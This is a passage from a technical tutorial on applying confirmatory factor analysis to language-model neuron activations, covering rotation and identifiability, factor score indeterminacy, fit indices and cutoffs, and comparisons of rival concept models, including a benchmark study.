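The new factors are uncorrelated, so neurons 1 and 2 should correlate at 0.564² + 0.414² = 0.49, and neurons 1 and 5 at 0.564² − 0.414² = 0.147. All 28 correlations are the same as before. Someone who saw only the last two columns would probably name the factors "something is wrong with this text" and "false rather than harmful". Those are reasonable concepts too, so the overseer cannot assume that a wrong rotation will look like nonsense.

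Assumptions about the factors' distribution, such as sparsity or non-Gaussianity, can also fix the rotation, but ordinary CFA uses only the covariances, so it has to fix the rotation with restrictions.

### How many restrictions, and where

T has m² entries, so the overseer needs at least m² restrictions on Λ and Φ together, as *Pathophysiological Domains Underlying the Metabolic Syndrome* (2016) explains. Setting each factor's variance to 1 provides m of them. The remaining m² − m are usually zeros in Λ, which means 2 zeros for two concepts, 90 for ten and 9,900 for a hundred.

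A rotation is a problem only if it satisfies every restriction in the model. *Structure Learning of Latent Factors via Clique Search on Correlation Thresholded Graphs* (2022) formally defines such a rotation as one that leaves Σ unchanged, keeps every fixed zero at zero and keeps the factor variances at 1. The aim is to place the zeros so that no such rotation remains, apart from changes of sign.

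Jöreskog proposed conditions for this in 1979. Each concept needs at least m − 1 neurons whose loading on it is fixed at zero. Those neurons' loadings on the other m − 1 concepts must also form a matrix of rank m − 1, so that no combination of the other concepts leaves all of these neurons unaffected. Cui and Xu (2025), in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models*, prove that for correlated factors these conditions are both necessary and sufficient when the model has exactly m² − m zeros. Extra zeros for one concept cannot make up for a shortage in another.

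A model can have the required number of zeros and still not fix the factors if the zeros are in the wrong places. Suppose the overseer adds a third concept, sarcasm, so that the model needs six zeros, two for each concept. Neurons 5 and 6 respond only to harmfulness, which gives two zeros for falsehood and two for sarcasm. Neurons 1 and 2 respond to falsehood and sarcasm but not to harmfulness, which gives the two zeros for harmfulness. That makes six, but any blend of falsehood and sarcasm also leaves neurons 5 and 6 unaffected, so the software may return two blends in place of the two concepts. Cui and Xu give a similar example with uncorrelated factors.

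Even well-placed zeros don't determine the sign of each factor. Peeters (2019), in *Rotational Uniqueness Conditions Under Oblique Factor Correlation Metric*, shows that one can still reverse any factor, although Jöreskog had conjectured that the conditions made the solution completely unique and many textbooks repeated this. In the example, reversing the falsehood factor would change the loadings of neurons 1 to 4 to −0.7 and the factor correlation to −0.3, and the factor would then measure truthfulness. The reversal is harmless in a single fit, but it can distort standard errors computed by refitting the model to resampled data if some refits return the reversed factor. To prevent this, Peeters requires one loading per factor to be positive, preferably one that the analyst expects to be large.

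All this assumes that the unique variances in Ψ have only one solution. Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980’s and the 1990’s*, treats this as a separate problem that comes before rotation. One factor and two variables never give a single solution, because a correlation of 0.49 could come from two loadings of 0.7, or from one of 0.98 and one of 0.5. Four variables are also too few for two factors without further restrictions. Steiger's rule of thumb is that p variables are almost certainly enough for m factors when (p − m)² exceeds p + m. Eight neurons and two factors meet this condition, since 36 exceeds 10.

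### The minimum tests nothing about the concepts

Suppose the overseer fixes only neuron 1's loading on harmfulness and neuron 5's loading on falsehood at zero, which is the minimum number of restrictions for two concepts. Peeters points out that a minimal set of restrictions only selects one rotation of the exploratory model. This model therefore fits the correlations as well as any other two-factor model. The factors would be named "falsehood" and "harmfulness" whatever the loadings of the other six neurons were.

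The overseer's concept model has eight zeros, and the data can contradict six of them. Counting degrees of freedom, the number of correlations minus the number of estimated values, confirms this. The full concept model estimates nine values from 28 correlations, which leaves 19 degrees of freedom. The version with only two zeros estimates 14 loadings and a factor correlation, which leaves 13. So 13 of the 19 degrees of freedom test only whether any two factors are enough, and the other six test which neurons belong to which concept. If the full model fits badly, the overseer should also fit the two-zero version. A good fit there would mean that the number of factors is right but the assignment of neurons is wrong.

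A larger share of the zeros can be tested in a large model. With 100 concepts and 1,000 neurons, each neuron assigned to one concept, 99,000 loadings are fixed at zero. Selecting the rotation uses 9,900 of these zeros, and the other 89,100 can be tested. But each loading that the overseer frees to improve the fit removes one testable zero.

The surplus zeros test whether some rotation satisfies all the zeros at once, but they do not test the factors' names. Swapping the words "falsehood" and "harmfulness" throughout the concept model leaves the equations unchanged, so the evidence that neurons 1 to 4 have to do with falsehood must come from elsewhere, such as the texts that activate them.

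### Anchor variables and cross-loadings

An anchor variable loads on only one factor; Cui and Xu call it "pure". Each anchor supplies m − 1 zeros, so one anchor for each of the m concepts supplies exactly the m² − m zeros needed. Every other neuron may then load on any of the factors. This suits an overseer who understands a few neurons well and knows little about the rest.

With only one anchor per concept, a wrong choice of anchor is also easy to miss. Suppose neuron 5, the only anchor for harmfulness, actually loads at 0.5 on harmfulness and at 0.3 on falsehood. Neuron 1 is a correct anchor for falsehood, and the other neurons are as before. The software will define the harmfulness factor as the mixture of the two concepts that neuron 5 shares with the other neurons. The estimated factor correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.69. Neurons 6 to 8, which actually respond only to harmfulness, appear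 to load on it at 0.92 and on falsehood at −0.42. The fit is perfect because the model has only the minimum number of zeros. Adding neuron 6 as a second anchor would expose the mistake, since no rotation gives both neurons a zero loading on falsehood.

A variable that loads on more than one factor, such as the neuron for the name "John" mentioned earlier, has a cross-loading. Cross-loadings are legitimate parts of a concept model if the overseer specifies them beforehand. Whether they make the factors ambiguous depends on the whole pattern of zeros.

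### Which patterns of zeros identify a concept

Chen, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data*, give an exact rule for one concept at a time. For each neuron, write down the set S of concepts on which it may load. Let p(S) be the share of neurons that have the set S, in the limit as the number of neurons grows. Concept k is identifiable if and only if

{k} = ⋂ S, over all sets S with k ∈ S and p(S) > 0

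In words, k must be the only concept that belongs to every set containing k, ignoring sets whose share of the neurons shrinks to zero. "Identifiable" means the distribution of the data determines the concept's values on all inputs, up to a constant multiplier. The theorem also assumes that no factor is a combination of the others and neurons with the same set have sufficiently different loadings.

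A large group of neurons that load on falsehood and harmfulness determines the plane spanned by these two factors, but not which directions in the plane are the factors. A group that loads on falsehood and sarcasm determines another plane, which meets the first in a line along the falsehood factor. If every group that involves falsehood also involved harmfulness, the planes would have more than this line in common.

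| Sets of concepts on which neurons load | Identifiable | Not identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| {falsehood}, {harmfulness} | both | |
| {falsehood}, {falsehood, harmfulness} | falsehood | harmfulness |
| {falsehood, harmfulness}, {falsehood, sarcasm}, {harmfulness, sarcasm} | all three | |
| {general, falsehood}, {general, harmfulness} | general | falsehood, harmfulness |

The second row corresponds to a small change in the eight-neuron example. Suppose the overseer cautiously lets neurons 5 to 8 load on falsehood as well as harmfulness. The original solution, with loadings of 0 on falsehood and 0.7 on harmfulness and a factor correlation of 0.3, still fits. However, loadings of 0.21 and 0.67 with a factor correlation of 0 fit exactly as well. Falsehood is the same factor in both solutions, but in the second, harmfulness excludes everything it shared with falsehood in the first. The overseer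 therefore could not tell whether the two concepts are correlated.

Recording more neurons of the same two kinds does not help estimate the second factor, because theory rules out any consistent estimate of it. Chen and colleagues simulated this pattern with 100 to 1,000 variables and 25 cases per variable. The estimated product of factor values and loadings still came steadily closer to the true product as the data grew, so an overseer who checked only the fit would not have noticed the problem.

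Nested concepts are likely to produce this pattern. If every neuron that responds to invented quotations also responds to falsehood in general, invented quotations cannot be a separate factor, however many such neurons there are. The overseer can discover this before recording any activations, because the rule depends only on the concept model.

The third row shows that anchors are not necessary, because all three concepts are identifiable even though each always occurs with another. With a finite number of neurons, Cui and Xu's conditions apply instead. Six neurons are then enough to fix the rotation, provided each pair of concepts has two neurons whose loadings are not proportional.

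### Broader concepts above narrower ones

An overseer may think that falsehood and harmfulness are both instances of a broader concept, such as "something is wrong with this text". Two common models can represent this. In a bifactor model, every neuron loads on a general factor and on one specific factor. In a hierarchical model, the broader factor affects the neurons only through the narrower factors.

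In the bifactor pattern, the last row of the table, the zeros alone do not identify the specific factors, because one can add any multiple of the general factor to a specific factor and adjust the general loadings to compensate. The usual solution is to require the specific factors to be uncorrelated with the general one, which rules out such additions. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for the case where the shared factor is a constant, and the same reasoning applies here.

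With only two narrower concepts, the correlations between neurons do not settle whether the broader concept exists. If all eight neurons load 0.383 on a general factor, each group also loads 0.586 on its own specific factor, and the three factors are uncorrelated, then neurons in the same group correlate at 0.383² + 0.586² = 0.49 and neurons in different groups at 0.383² = 0.147. The model with two correlated factors gives exactly the same correlations.

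The hierarchical model has the same difficulty, since two unknown loadings on the broader factor must account for a single factor correlation of 0.3. Three narrower concepts give three correlations and three loadings, which still leaves nothing to test. Four give six correlations and four loadings, so the data can contradict the hypothesis of a single broader concept.

### A looser choice

Most of the loadings that a large concept model fixes at zero are probably not exactly zero. A neuron for false claims might load on sarcasm at 0.03, and with enough prompts a strict test will reject the zero. Exploratory structural equation modelling, which Asparouhov and Muthén described in 2009, avoids this problem by estimating all the loadings freely and then rotating them towards a pattern that is easy to interpret.

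*Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lᵖ Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022) describes how to find such a rotation. The analyst first computes any convenient solution with uncorrelated factors, then searches for the rotation that minimises a measure of how far the loadings are from sparse, such as the sum of their absolute values. For the eight neurons, this sum is 5.6 in the original solution and 7.8 in the one with η₁ and η₂, so the search would rank the original higher.

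The drawback is that the fit no longer tests the concept model, because every rotation fits equally well. The overseer then has to compare the estimated loadings with the expected ones and decide how large an unexpected loading must be to count against the hypothesis. This comparison gives weaker evidence than a confirmatory model that fits, but it is more informative than one that fails because of many trivial cross-loadings.

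Peeters argues in the 2026 paper on factor indeterminacy that specifying in advance which loadings are zero becomes impractical with hundreds or thousands of variables, and recommends choosing the variables with the intended factors in mind and then estimating the loadings freely. The looser model can also serve as the exploratory first stage described earlier, by finding substantial cross-loadings for a confirmatory model to test on new prompts.

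### Factor scores stay uncertain

Even if the overseer has fixed the rotation and knows Λ, Φ and Ψ exactly, a factor's value on a particular prompt, called its factor score, is still uncertain. Peeters explains this by counting dimensions. The p neurons provide p numbers per prompt, but the model has p + m unobserved ones: the m factors and a unique part for each neuron. Steiger stresses that this isn't a sampling problem. A larger sample doesn't help because each additional prompt adds its own unknowns.

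The best linear estimate of a factor is a weighted sum of the activations. Let ρ be its correlation with the true factor. For a single factor, Peeters's general formula reduces to

ρ² = s/(1 + s), where s = λ₁²/ψ₁ + … + λₚ²/ψₚ

and ψⱼ is the unique variance of neuron j. A neuron with a loading of 0.7 contributes 0.49/0.51 = 0.96 to s. Four of them give s = 3.84 and ρ² = 0.79.

The remaining 21% of the factor's variance is unrelated to the four activations. One can construct a variable that satisfies the model completely by adding to the best estimate any random quantity that has this variance and is independent of the activations. Subtracting the same quantity gives a second admissible factor. The two have equal loadings and imply the same Σ, but they correlate at only ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1, or 0.59, which is the lowest correlation possible between two admissible versions of the factor.

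| Neurons | ρ², loadings of 0.7 | Lowest correlation | ρ², loadings of 0.2 | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.14 | −0.71 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.29 | −0.41 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

When ρ² is below one half, the lowest correlation is negative, so two variables that fit the model equally well as the falsehood factor could rank the prompts in roughly opposite orders. A correlated second factor raises ρ² very little. In the eight-neuron example, taking harmfulness into account raises ρ² for falsehood from 0.79 to 0.80.

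Peeters proves that the indeterminacy disappears as the number of variables goes to infinity, and only then. The proof requires each factor to keep a fixed fraction of the variables, and the non-zero loadings to stay above some minimum relative to the unique variances. These requirements conflict to some extent with having many zero loadings. If 1,000 neurons divide equally among 100 concepts, each concept has only ten neurons, and with loadings of 0.7 the second row of the table applies. Peeters notes that sparse loadings reduce determinacy for this reason.

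Broader concepts in a hierarchical model are less well determined because they are measured through a few narrower ones. Even if the overseer knew the values of three narrower factors exactly, and each loaded at 0.7 on the broader factor, ρ² would be 0.74 and the lowest correlation 0.48.

### The dispute over whether this matters

The problem is almost as old as factor analysis. The statistician E. B. Wilson raised it in a review of Spearman's 1927 book on intelligence, showing that more than one constructed variable could serve as general intelligence. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, complains that many researchers have never heard of it because few textbooks mention it.

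In the 1980s, David Bartholomew argued that indeterminacy posed no special problem. A factor is a random variable, so its value given the activations has a probability distribution, and the analyst should report how wide that distribution is. If everything is normally distributed, a prompt with an estimated falsehood score of 1 has a 95% interval from 0.11 to 1.89 with four neurons, and from 0.80 to 1.20 with a hundred. Maraun (1996), in *Metaphor Taken as Math*, described the debate as between two interpretations of indeterminacy. According to Peeters, Maraun rejected Bartholomew's interpretation in favour of the view that many different variables fit the model equally well. The replies in the same journal issue disagreed sharply.

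Other defenders appealed to an infinite domain of further variables that would load on the same factors and so determine them. Steiger calls this circular, because nobody can define the domain without already assuming the factors. Steiger also argues that adding variables over a series of studies does not avoid the objection, because at every stage the factor is only as determinate as the largest set of variables so far makes it.

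Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that analysts should report the uncertainty, but denies that this solves the problem. The best estimates do not behave as the model requires. With four neurons their variance is 0.79 instead of 1, and they correlate with the estimated unique parts. Peeters also argues, against common opinion, that the problem matters even to analysts who don't need factor scores. The same loadings are compatible with very different factors, so analysts cannot strictly infer a factor's meaning from its loadings.

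Steiger's objection has less force for a neural network than for a questionnaire, because the neurons form a finite list and the overseer can easily record more of them and fit a larger factor model to check whether they load on the same factor. The rest of the criticism still applies to interpreting the factor, though not to testing the concept model, since all admissible factors imply the same correlations. If an overseer calls the common factor of four neurons "falsehood", those neurons only partly determine that factor, and the rest of it could be anything uncorrelated with them.

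This matters most for a monitor that uses the scores to decide which prompts to flag. Chen and colleagues prove that if a factor is identifiable, the proportion of pairs of cases that its estimated scores put in the wrong order falls to zero as the numbers of cases and variables both grow, provided not too many cases have nearly equal values. For any finite set of neurons, the overseer can compute ρ² from the estimated loadings and decide whether it is high enough for the monitor's purpose.

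## Fitting the model and judging how well it fits

Once the overseer has fixed the zeros, the software estimates the remaining parameters by bringing the covariances the model implies as close as possible to the observed ones. Some distance always remains. It is easy to compute, but statisticians still disagree about how much of it should count against a model.

### From activations to a chi-square

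The input is the sample covariance table S. Its entry for two neurons is the product of their deviations from their own averages, summed over all N prompts and divided by N − 1. With eight neurons, S contains 8 variances and 28 covariances, or 36 numbers in total. The concept model in the example has 17 free parameters (eight loadings, eight unique variances and the factor correlation), which leaves 19 degrees of freedom. This is the same as in the earlier count because the eight unique variances only serve to match the eight variances.

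The most common method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that minimise the discrepancy

F = ln|Σ| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − p

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ, tr adds up the diagonal entries of a table and p is the number of neurons. F is zero if Σ equals S and positive otherwise. The software starts from a rough guess and adjusts all 17 parameters until no small change reduces F any further. If the activations are jointly normal, these are the parameter values that make the observed covariances most probable.

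If the model predicts zero correlation between two standardised neurons but their actual correlation is r, the formula reduces to F = −ln(1 − r²). F is then 0.022 when r is 0.147 and 0.275 when r is 0.49, so large errors raise F much more than small ones.

Multiplying the minimum of F by N − 1 gives the chi-square statistic. If the concept model is exactly right, chi-square averages 19 in the eight-neuron example and exceeds 30.1 in 5% of samples. A value above 30.1 is evidence that at least one restriction is false.

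The 5% figure assumes that the N rows are independent and normally distributed, and activations can easily violate both assumptions. N should count texts or prompt families, not tokens, so that the rows are independent. Many neurons are nearly silent on most inputs and very active on a few, so their activations have heavy tails, which can inflate chi-square. Suppose the activations have an elliptical joint distribution, which generalises the normal, with an excess kurtosis of 6 instead of the normal's 0. The chi-square of a correct model would then be about three times too large, averaging 57 instead of 19, and the overseer would reject nearly every correct concept model. Robust maximum likelihood keeps the same estimates but rescales the statistic to correct for the heavy tails.

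### When the software finds no usable solution

The search for a minimum can fail to converge, or it can end at impossible values, such as a negative unique variance or a factor correlation above 1.

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, an early attempt to apply CFA to language models, ran into several of these problems. It used a 60-item personality questionnaire built around six traits, and collected answers from 365 people and about 400 sets of answers from each of three OpenAI models that are now long out of date. The six-factor model fitted the human answers only moderately. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the software returned factor correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 it did not converge. GPT-4 Turbo answered some items identically every time, and an item without variance has no correlations to analyse. The paper suggests that the traits may not exist in these models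 at all.

That is one possible explanation, but such failures also have more ordinary causes, such as nearly duplicate variables or a sample too small for the model. An overseer could have the same problems with activations. A neuron that is inactive on every prompt has no variance, and two neurons that always fire together make S almost impossible to invert. If the software finds no proper solution, the overseer should look for causes like these before concluding that the concepts are wrong.

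### Four measures of fit

Chi-square grows with the number of prompts. Kenny (2024), in *Measuring Model Fit*, considers it a reasonable measure of fit for about 75 to 200 cases, but notes that it is almost always significant with 400 or more. An overseer can easily run 100,000 prompts, and no concept model is exactly right, so the test will reject nearly every model. Fit indices are meant to measure how wrong a model is, regardless of sample size.

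The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

Subtracting df removes the part of chi-square that a correct model would produce on average, and dividing by N − 1 removes the effect of sample size. A value of zero indicates the best fit.

The comparative fit index (CFI) and the Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) compare the model with a baseline in which all neurons are uncorrelated. The baseline estimates only the eight variances, so it has 36 − 8 = 28 degrees of freedom. With the subscript b for the baseline, the formulas are

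CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²_b − df_b)

TLI = (χ²_b/df_b − χ²/df) / (χ²_b/df_b − 1)

Both are near 1 when the model removes almost all of the baseline's misfit.

The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is the square root of the average squared difference between the observed and implied correlations, taken over the 36 entries of the table.

To illustrate the formulas with invented results, suppose the overseer fits the two-concept model to 500 prompts and gets a chi-square of 76, with a baseline chi-square of 1,500. The right-hand column shows what the same degree of misfit would produce with 100,000 prompts.

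| | 500 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square (19 degrees of freedom) | 76 | about 11,440 |
| Baseline chi-square (28 degrees of freedom) | 1,500 | about 295,000 |
| RMSEA | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| CFI | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| TLI | 0.943 | 0.943 |

For 500 prompts, the RMSEA is √[57/(19 × 499)] and the CFI is 1 − 57/1,472. Chi-square rises 150-fold between the columns, but both indices stay the same. The RMSEA's 90% confidence interval narrows from about 0.060–0.096 with 500 prompts to about 0.076–0.079 with 100,000.

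The indices also penalise complexity differently, which matters when an overseer is tempted to free more loadings. Kenny defines an index's penalty as the amount chi-square must fall per extra parameter for the index to stay the same. For the RMSEA and the TLI, the penalty is the ratio of chi-square to degrees of freedom, which is 4 here. For the CFI, it is only 1. The SRMR has no penalty, so freeing loadings will generally lower it even if those loadings are meaningless.

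All four indices describe the average fit of the whole model. *The Ethical Use of Fit Indices in Structural Equation Modeling* (2021) warns that a model with some good and some bad parts can get the same value as one that is mediocre throughout. For example, if 27 of the 28 correlations matched perfectly and the last was off by 0.2, the SRMR would be 0.033, which most researchers would call good. But that pair of neurons might share a concept missing from the overseer's list.

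### Where the usual cutoffs come from

Most researchers compare these indices with fixed cutoffs. The standard ones are a CFI of at least 0.95, an RMSEA of at most 0.06 and an SRMR of at most 0.08. By these cutoffs, the assumed model passes on the CFI and fails on the RMSEA. Its TLI is just below the usual cutoff of 0.95.

The cutoffs come from *Cutoff criteria for fit indexes in covariance structure analysis* (Hu and Bentler, 1999), which recommended reporting the SRMR together with one other index. Hu and Bentler simulated data from models with three factors and five measured variables per factor. They fitted correct models and models that wrongly left out cross-loadings or factor covariances, then looked for cutoffs that separated the two. *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices* (Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner, 2023) reports more than 95,000 citations of this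 work and adds that Hu and Bentler warned against generalising the cutoffs too far.

Groskurth and colleagues tested how far the cutoffs generalise. They simulated about six million datasets, varying the number of variables, the loadings, the sample size, the shape of the distributions and the estimation method. For each setting they found the cutoff that would reject a correct model 5% of the time. With six variables, a sample of 200 and loadings of 0.4, that CFI cutoff was 0.813. Raising only the loadings, to 0.8, moved it to 0.979. The usual 0.95 would therefore reject many correct models in the first case and be too lenient in the second.

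More importantly for concept models, they found that when a two-factor model left out real cross-loadings and the factors were correlated, the fit indices improved as the number of missing cross-loadings grew, because the other parameters absorbed the error. The true factor correlation was 0.30, but the median estimate rose to 0.46 when 17% of the variables had a missing cross-loading and to 0.54 when 33% did. An overseer in this position would see a well-fitting model in which falsehood and harmfulness seem closely related, when in fact some neurons respond to both.

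Mistakes about how concepts relate to one another can also be hard to detect. In *The Devil is Mainly in the Nuisance Parameters*, Heene, Maraun and colleagues simulated models that were wrong about how the factors affect one another. They tested seven fit indices with accepted cutoffs, including four designed to detect this kind of error. None gave an entirely satisfactory balance between false alarms and missed errors.

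### Weak loadings can make a wrong model look good

The second overseer's model from the earlier example has one factor for all eight neurons, but the data come from two factors that correlate at 0.3. The table shows the values that the model's fit indices would approach as the sample grows, for three sizes of the true loadings.

| True loadings | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.217 | 0.161 | 0.59 |
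| 0.4 | 0.066 | 0.049 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 0.027 | 0.71 |

The model makes the same error in every row by merging the same two concepts. With loadings of 0.3, however, the RMSEA and SRMR are both well within their cutoffs, because the true correlations are only 0.09 within a concept and 0.027 between concepts. A model that sets every correlation to 0.054 is off by at most 0.036.

The CFI stays low because it divides the model's misfit by the baseline's, which also shrinks. It is still not a reliable safeguard, because when correlations are weak the baseline already fits fairly well, and a trivial error can also push the CFI down. Kenny advises against computing the CFI when the baseline's RMSEA is below 0.158. In the last two rows the baseline's RMSEA is about 0.10 and 0.06, so anyone following that advice would discard the only index that detects the error.

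The test detects errors more reliably with more prompts. In the last row, the one-factor model's chi-square averages about 33 with 500 prompts, close to the 5% limit of 31.4 for its 20 degrees of freedom, so the test misses the merged concepts nearly half the time. With 100,000 prompts, the chi-square averages about 2,730, and the test detects them easily. However, with that many prompts it would also reject models with harmless errors.

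Psychometricians call this the reliability paradox, because poorer measurement produces better fit. *Psychometric Properties of the Italian Version of the Young Schema Questionnaire L-3* (2018) repeats a recommendation by McNeish and colleagues to report the loadings next to the fit indices. This advice suits activations well because many neurons probably respond only slightly to any concept on the overseer's list, and a low RMSEA means little if the loadings are around 0.3.

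### Cutoffs made for the model at hand

Methodologists increasingly recommend tailored or "dynamic" cutoffs, which are set for the particular model and data. Groskurth and colleagues explain that a researcher can get them by looking up a similar setting in a table, entering the setting's features in a regression formula, or running a new simulation. Their tables cover at most 12 variables, two factors and 2,000 cases, so an overseer would nearly always need a new simulation.

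The simplest version is to treat the fitted concept model as true, generate many datasets of the same size from it, fit the model to each, and find the value that the index exceeds only 5% of the time. For the eight neurons with 500 normally distributed prompts, theory gives this cutoff without simulation. Chi-square exceeds 30.1 in 5% of samples, which corresponds to an RMSEA of 0.034 and, with the assumed baseline, a CFI of 0.992. The assumed model has an RMSEA of 0.078 and a CFI of 0.961, both well outside these cutoffs.

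If the activations are heavy-tailed, the overseer needs a different simulation. The overseer can transform the real activations linearly so that their covariances match the concept model exactly, then repeatedly draw random prompts from the transformed data and refit the model to each draw. This makes the concept model true of the transformed data while keeping most of the irregularity of real activations.

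A cutoff of this kind is the chi-square test expressed on a different scale. With 100,000 prompts, the RMSEA cutoff falls to 0.0024, which no realistic concept model will meet. The overseer therefore also has to decide which errors matter. For example, they might accept stray cross-loadings of 0.05 but not two merged concepts. They then need to simulate data with each error to see how the index is distributed in each case. *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* (2025) uses a method from medical testing to pick the cutoff that best separates two such distributions. If the distributions overlap heavily, no cutoff can tell the errors apart, and the overseer needs different evidence.

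Tailored cutoffs are not always stricter. In *Time for a Measurement Check-Up* (2022), a study of questionnaires about relationship satisfaction, the models had mixed fit by the traditional cutoffs but good fit by dynamic ones.

### Comparing rival concept models

Fit indices are more dependable for choosing between models of the same data than for judging one model alone, according to *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (2023). For example, if the eight neurons again have loadings of 0.7 but falsehood and harmfulness correlate at 0.9, the one-factor model would reach an RMSEA of 0.049, an SRMR of 0.021 and a CFI of 0.98 with unlimited data. These values pass every standard cutoff, so an overseer who tested only this model would conclude that there is a single concept.

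Fitting the two-factor model to the same data reveals the mistake. The one-factor model is the special case in which the factor correlation equals 1, so the two differ by one degree of freedom. With 500 prompts, the extra parameter lowers chi-square by about 25 on average. If there were only one concept, chi-square would fall by more than 3.84 in at most 5% of samples.

Two common criteria, the AIC and the BIC, can compare rival models even when neither model is a special case of the other. Both take −2 times the log-likelihood of the data and add a penalty for each parameter, so lower values are better. The penalty per parameter is 2 for the AIC and the natural logarithm of the number of prompts for the BIC, which is 6.2 with 500 prompts and 11.5 with 100,000. The two-factor model would have the lower value on both criteria here.

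A comparison can only find the best of the models that the overseer thought of, and that one may still be poor. Very large samples also favour complicated models, because almost any extra parameter will capture some real but trivial covariance.

### Six structures for benchmark answers

*AI Cartography* makes the most thorough comparison of this kind on language models, though it analyses answers to benchmark questions rather than activations. The data cover 4,287 models submitted to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. Each model is a case, and each question is a measured variable, scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The questions come from six benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, difficult reasoning tasks, multi-step reasoning about stories, and following instructions.

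The researchers compared six hypotheses about what makes the answers vary together:

- Independent factors: each benchmark measures its own ability, and the abilities are uncorrelated.
- One general factor: a single ability explains all the correlations.
- Hierarchical: each benchmark has its own ability, and a general ability makes these correlate.
- Correlated factors: each benchmark has its own ability, and any two abilities may correlate.
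- Bifactor: every question depends on a general ability and on a separate one for its benchmark, all uncorrelated.
- Correlated bifactor: the same, but the benchmark abilities may correlate with one another.

The benchmarks contained over 20,000 questions, too many for one factor model, so the researchers drew 400 random subsets with a few questions from each benchmark and fitted all six structures to each subset. They then combined the results with a meta-analytic regression, so that the conclusions would not depend on a lucky choice of questions.

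They added two checks that most factor analyses lack. First, they predicted held-out answers and scored the predictions by mean absolute error and by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Second, they assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refit the models. If a structure fits almost as well with scrambled groups, we can learn little about the real groups from its fit.

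| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | CFI with scrambled groups | AUC | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.76 | (no groups) | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Hierarchical | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

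Five of the six structures fit by the usual RMSEA cutoff, but none fit by the CFI or SRMR. The SRMR ranged from about 0.10 to 0.22. The researchers point out that the standard cutoffs come from much smaller samples and fewer variables than theirs.

The correlated bifactor model had the lowest RMSEA and the highest CFI, and likelihood comparisons favoured it over the plain bifactor model in every subset. Judged by fit alone, it was the best model, but its AUC was 0.77, against 0.95 for the plain bifactor model. Even with questions assigned to benchmarks at random, it had a higher CFI than the plain bifactor model had with the correct assignment. Most of its advantage therefore comes from flexibility rather than from grouping the questions correctly. The researchers preferred the plain bifactor model and treated the correlated version as an upper limit on how well a flexible structure could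 fit.

They present held-out prediction as a test for overfitting, but overfitting does not easily explain all of their results. The correlated-factor and hierarchical models fit almost equally well, and with six factors they differ by only nine parameters (15 correlations against six loadings on the general ability). With thousands of cases, nine extra parameters should barely affect prediction, yet the AUC is 0.73 for one model and 0.94 for the other. Some of the gap may come from how the software estimated factor scores for the correlated models.

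The independent-factor model showed the opposite pattern, with by far the worst fit but one of the best AUCs. This is probably because a model's other answers on the same benchmark provide most of the information needed to predict its next one, so ignoring the correlations between benchmarks barely worsens prediction. Good prediction therefore doesn't show that a structure is correct either. The independent model would be plainly wrong for an overseer who cares about how concepts relate.

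Finally, the researchers looked for correlations that the factors had not explained. They averaged the expected changes that accompany modification indices, which estimate how much the fit would improve if one fixed parameter were freed. All six structures underestimated the correlations between questions from different benchmarks, and some pairs of questions remained correlated even under the best-fitting structures, so benchmark names only partly indicate what the questions have in common.

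The factor analysis treats the submissions as independent, but many are modified copies of a few base models, so there are far fewer than 4,287 independent cases. The later parts of the study do model this dependence. Bifactor models are also known to exaggerate general factors in human data, and nobody has established whether they do so for language models.

The two checks can be applied to activations more readily than the results can. An overseer could randomly reassign neurons to concepts a few hundred times, keeping the number of neurons per concept the same, and refit the model each time. If the original assignment does not fit clearly better than the random ones, its good fit is not evidence for the concept model. The overseer could also repeat the analysis on different subsets of the neurons that should measure each concept.

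### Fit and prediction are different questions

Hardy (2026), in *Refactor Analysis*, examined the gap between fit and prediction in one-factor models of yes-or-no data. The usual indices compare a model with a table of correlations, which only summarises the data. Hardy instead used the one-factor solution to rebuild the data itself. One factor analysis gives a number for each variable, and a second, on the transposed table, gives a number for each case. The product of the two numbers predicts the corresponding cell. In a stricter version, Hardy predicted blocks of cells whose rows and columns were both held out. Across 200 public datasets, the usual indices agreed closely with one another but were only weakly related to how well the model recovered the data, especially the held-out blocks.

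This is partly expected. If the true loadings are 0.3, a correct one-factor model fits the correlations perfectly but explains only 9% of each variable's variance, so it predicts individual values badly. Fit depends on the pattern of the correlations, while recovery also depends on their strength. An overseer who wants to know whether a list of concepts has the right structure needs good fit, and one who plans to build a monitor also needs good recovery.

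The overseer can also compare rival concept models by how well they predict activations. After fitting each model on some of the prompts, the overseer can use it to predict each neuron's activation on new prompts from the activations of the others. In the original example, the correct two-factor model predicts 37% of each neuron's variance from the other seven. The one-factor model predicts 34% for one concept's neurons but only 10% for the other's, because its single factor mostly reflects the first group. The overseer would learn that the one-factor model is worse and which neurons it describes poorly.

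## Using modification indices to look for missing concepts

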